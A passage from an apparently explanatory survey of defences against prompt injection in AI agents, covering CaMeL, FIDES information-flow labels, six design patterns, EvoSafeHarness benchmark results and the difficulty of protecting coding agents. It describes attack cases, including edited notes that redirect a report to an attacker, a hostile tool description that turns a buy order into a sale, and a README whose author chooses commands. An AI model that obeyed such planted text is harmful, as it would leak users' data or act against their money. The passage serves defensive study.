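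The plan alone would not have protected the report. If an attacker had replaced the client's address in the notes with their own, the program would have followed every step of the plan and emailed the report to the attacker.

Even with the policy, an attacker who can edit the notes can delete the address, so that the task fails, or substitute another one and hope that the user confirms it without checking. If the program had also put a summary of the notes into the message, the attacker could have used that text to, perhaps, ask a colleague to approve a payment. But they can't make the program open the user's login keys or call a tool that isn't in the plan.

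The policy also blocks the legitimate task, in which the user wants the report sent to an address in the notes. A confirmation request solves this if it shows the actual address and its source. But if the agent asked too often, users would get used to approving requests without reading them, as they can with any other approval dialog.

Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieves provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents under attack. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated environments: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. The security guarantee covers the paths that the policies control, but not whether a summary is accurate or the user chose good policies.

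### Label tracking with FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a planner that chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program. A program around the planner labels everything in the conversation by integrity (who could have written it) and confidentiality (who may read it). If *W* is the set of possible writers and *R* the set of permitted readers, a text made from *x* and *y* has the labels

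*W*(*xy*) = *W*(*x*) ∪ *W*(*y*) and *R*(*xy*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

A text that combines two documents has more possible writers and fewer permitted readers than either document alone. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's current one, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. Trusted data stays visible, so the planner sees more than it would if FIDES hid every result.

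FIDES then enforces two kinds of policy before a tool call. The first requires an action with consequences to come from a trusted context, where the planner chose the action without having read untrusted text. The second allows information to go only to people whom its label permits to read it. A policy can also set different rules for different inputs to the same tool. For example, it can require a message's recipient to come from trusted data but allow the message itself to draw on a web search.

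Some tasks require the planner to know what a variable contains. If the planner opens an untrusted variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and FIDES refuses later actions that need a trusted context. Alternatively, the planner can ask a reader without tools for a restricted answer. For example, it needs only a yes or no to learn whether any of three emails asks for a meeting. An attacker can cause a false yes but can't pass instructions to the planner in a one-bit answer. In the earlier example, the reader could choose from a list of the user's existing clients, so an attacker could get the report sent to the wrong client but not to a stranger. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so they didn't measure how much it helps.

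The FIDES tests mainly used GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without protection and never against FIDES with its policies enforced. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the team inspected them and decided that none was real. The cases the team dismissed across all the planners tested included attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or breaking confidentiality. Such attacks may still matter to the person who reads the text.

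The table shows the share of tasks finished when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, which is what most developers already have and would compare it with. The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8 points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kinds of policy.

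Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which sometimes confused variables or failed to query them. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES finished 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16 points. Current models would probably handle variables better still. Other losses come from the design itself. In many banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment or account change because the file is untrusted.

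The guarantee also has limits that a better model won't remove. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a poisoned tool server. It restricts direct flows of data but not implicit ones, in which someone infers a secret from the agent's actions. If an agent contacts a website only when a secret begins with a certain letter, the visit reveals that letter even though the request contains no secret text. Novee's attack through Hugging Face download counts also conveyed information through the pattern of requests.

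Someone also has to assign the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This is reasonable for testing the mechanism, but a company deploying an agent doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. If it labels a field as trusted and an attacker can write there, FIDES will apply its rules correctly but treat the attacker's text as trusted.

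### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models (*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 2025). They recommend building each agent for one application, and describe six ways to limit what it can do after it has received untrusted text.

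| Pattern | What it prevents | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from fixed actions and never receives their results | Text in the results can't reach the model | Influence the choice through the user's request |
| Plan then execute: the model fixes its tool calls before reading any results | Planted text can't add a tool to the plan | Change what the planned calls contain |
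| Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | One document can't affect how the agent treats another | Get their own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM: the planner and reader split | The planner never receives untrusted text | Corrupt the reader's answer |
| Code then execute: the planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Planted text can't change the program | Corrupt the values the program uses |
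| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Text in the prompt can't steer the answer | Steer it through the retrieved data |

The last pattern mostly protects a business from its own customers. For example, a car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's message into a database query and delete the message before writing a quote, so a demand for a huge discount has no effect on the quote's wording.

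A fixed plan provides less protection when its tools are flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. If a model without tools instead reads each file and answers only whether it is a tax document, planted text can do little more than send its own file to the wrong folder.

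The paper works through ten applications, including a medical chatbot and a programming agent, but it doesn't measure how many tasks the resulting agents complete or how many attacks they stop. Its advice is strongest for narrow agents, where the developer can list every action in advance.

### Fitting the harness to the model

CaMeL and FIDES apply the same restrictions to every model. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this sacrifices useful work, because a strict design like CaMeL adds little security to a model that already resists most attacks, though the same restrictions "may be essential" for a weaker one.

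One system searches automatically for a harness suited to one model and one kind of work. A designer component writes a plain-language safety policy and code that checks tool calls. A second component, which hasn't received the test tasks, rejects rules that depend on details such as a particular file name. The system then measures how many tasks the agent finishes and how many attacks succeed, and the designer uses the failures to write the next version. Measuring both makes the search less likely to select a harness that is safe only because it refuses everything.

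In the team's AgentDojo test, no attacks succeeded with either CaMeL or EvoSafeHarness, but the two differed greatly in how much work the agent finished.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Tasks finished, no defence | Tasks finished, CaMeL | Tasks finished, EvoSafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 79.3% | 33.1% | 79.3% |
| MiMo V2.5-Pro | 20.0% | 76.7% | 51.9% | 79.3% |
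| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 62.1% | 58.6% | 37.9% | 89.7% |

The first and last rows fit the argument well. CaMeL more than halved the number of tasks GLM-5.2 finished and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. It lowered DeepSeek V4-Pro's task completion rate by 21 percentage points but cut its attack success rate from 62% to zero.

The team's larger test, on simulated services from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, provides less support for CaMeL. It covered five models in three kinds of work (file management, finance and telecom support), with 30 ordinary tasks and 35 indirect attacks in each. With Sonnet 4.6, the safest of the five, CaMeL prevented about 4 of the 8 indirect attacks that succeeded without it, but the agent no longer finished about 19 of the 76 tasks it had finished before. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of the weakest, CaMeL prevented about 12 of 64 attacks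 and lost about 12 of 82 tasks. It prevented more attacks per lost task with the weaker model, but was far from sufficient because most of the attacks still succeeded.

CaMeL's poor result here may have more to do with the setup than the design. It helped with file management but hardly at all with finance or telecom. Li, Ma and colleagues adapted each older defence once and used it unchanged everywhere, while EvoSafeHarness received a new harness for each model and kind of work. CaMeL relies on policies that fit the tools, so someone deploying it would normally write separate ones for a bank. The benchmark also includes attacks through tool descriptions, which designs that treat those descriptions as trusted, such as FIDES, are not built to stop.

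On AgentDojo, CaMeL's average of 41.0% across the three models is much lower than the 77% that Maloyan and Namiot cite, but these figures are also hard to compare because the tests used different models, a subset of the tasks and a version of CaMeL that a rival team adapted. EvoSafeHarness raised DeepSeek V4-Pro's score from 58.6% to 89.7%. Blocking dangerous calls probably doesn't explain all of that gain, so the search may also have found better instructions for ordinary work.

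EvoSafeHarness has this flexibility but not the guarantee, because some of its harnesses rely on a model's judgement. In a test of one harness against adaptive attacks, an automated attacker revised each injection after studying the agent's previous response. The attack success rate rose from 10.7% to 17.9% after 16 attempts per task. The increase was moderate, but the attacker had far fewer attempts than in the search by He and colleagues, and the test covered only one model, GLM-5.2. A new version of the model might also require a new search for a harness.

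Every harness that the search produced compared the agent's actions with the user's request. Only two of the fifteen in the larger test also scanned incoming text for injections, and both protected Sonnet 4.6. The scanner is a copy of the agent's model, so it tends to miss whatever would fool the agent. In one finance task, a hostile tool description changed an order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The harness never identified the planted text, but it rejected the sale because the user had asked to buy. Another harness allowed the agent to sell an asset or pay an outside account, but not both, since together they could empty the user's account.

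The search can easily produce rules that fit the tasks it uses rather than the underlying danger. When the team removed the component that rejects overly specific rules, the selected harnesses did as well as before on those tasks, but their combined score for usefulness and safety on new tasks fell by an average of 19.5 points.

### Partial versions in commercial harnesses

Claude Code and Codex don't use the planner and reader split in their ordinary loops, but both products do use parts of these designs.

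Claude Code's auto mode withholds tool outputs from its classifier, which protects the classifier in much the same way that the split protects a planner, though the main model still reads the planted text. Codex's default network block removes one of the trifecta's three parts from shell commands, but not from tool servers. Claude in Chrome's Manual mode is a loose form of plan then execute, because the approved plan limits which sites the agent visits but not what it does on each one.

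OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and that they need to keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds. CaMeL checks each tool call for the same reason. A permission check alone, however, doesn't track where the values in the call came from. Microsoft has released FIDES's code publicly, with a tutorial, so developers can try label tracking in their own agents.

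### Why coding is the hard case

All these designs work best when the user's request contains enough information to plan the task. If the request is "Send today's schedule to my boss", the agent can choose its tools before it opens the calendar. But if it is "Set this up so that the tests run", the agent has to read the cloned project's README to find the commands before it can plan.

A planner could write a program that reads the README and runs whatever commands the README contains. The README's author would then choose the commands, even though the program is fixed. If the planner reads the README itself, FIDES would label the conversation as untrusted and refuse the installation. The same conflict blocked the banking tasks, and it would come up in most coding sessions.

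AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark, tests this kind of work directly, with tasks that include legitimate third-party instructions the agent needs to follow. In tests by Li, Ma and colleagues, CaMeL finished none of these tasks with any of the three models, while the harness from their AgentDojo search finished 75.0% without a successful attack. Chaowei Xiao, a member of the team, also co-wrote AgentDyn, and a fault in the adapted version of CaMeL could have contributed to its score of zero. But CaMeL's planner can't read instructions in outside text, so it was likely to do badly on these tasks anyway.

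A reader that can give only restricted answers can restore some of the lost functionality. It could report which of three common installers the project uses, which Python version it needs and which packages it lists. The planner would then follow a standard procedure for that installer. This would work for many ordinary projects but fail on those with unusual setup steps. The name of a malicious package would also fit the format, so the agent would still need to check packages before installing them, for example with the hook that Bagmar and Saraf built.

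Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a similar restriction for programming agents that use third-party code. A reader model converts the code's documentation into a strict list of functions, with each name limited to, say, 30 characters, and the agent receives only that list. The conversion would probably remove an injection, but it would also remove the examples and explanations that make documentation useful. The agent also couldn't fix a bug in third-party code this way, because it would have to read the code.

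Label tracking is also harder with a shell. It works well with a tool that reads one email or sends one message, because the tool's inputs and outputs are clear. But a single shell command can read many files, combine them and contact a server. When it is uncertain which data affected a result, FIDES labels the result as if it depended on everything the tool may have read. For an unrestricted shell, that could be nearly every file on the computer, so almost every result would be labeled both untrusted and confidential. A sandbox that limits which files a command can reach would make these labels more useful.

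Developers can still apply strict rules to the few actions that send work outside the project, such as publishing a package or pushing to a shared branch. Those actions could require a direct request from the user, while the agent reads and edits freely in a sandbox that holds no secrets. But a hijacked agent can also put the harmful action into code that the developer later runs. Developers therefore have to review the code before running it outside the sandbox, since a label recording where it came from doesn't show whether it is safe.
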